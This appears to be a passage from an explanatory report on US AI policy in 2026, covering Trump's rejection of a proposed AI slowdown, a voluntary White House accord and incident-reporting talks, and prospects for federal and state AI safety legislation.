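Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On the call with Huang that month, he told a technology conference that "the whole thing is a hoax", but conceded that "we have to be careful".

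His administration has been less dismissive in practice. It agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in late September the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord that recommends outside scrutiny like that of Amodei's evaluators. In November a White House task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI, as well as national standards for AI companies to report safety incidents. By the end of the month the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, and a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to lapse in early December.

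Congress has passed no major AI safety law. In September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged such a law unlikely before a serious incident. Two months later the Democrats won both houses, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing comprehensive legislation for January. That legislation would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. The states can act sooner. In 2025 California passed a law on the most advanced models, and New York has a similar one, although Trump signed an order late that year to curb state AI laws.
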